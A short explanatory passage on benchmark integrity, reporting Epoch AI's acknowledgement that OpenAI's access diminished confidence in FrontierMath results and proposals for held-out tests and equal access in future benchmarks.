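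An outside group could write a larger reserved set of questions to the developer's published specification, without showing the developer the questions or answers before the test. Epoch AI has acknowledged that OpenAI's access "diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results. For future benchmarks, it has promised to keep ownership and give all AI companies equal access, either by publishing the questions or by charging any company a fee to use them. A developer could still pay for a difficult test under those terms, but it would not get exclusive access to the questions.
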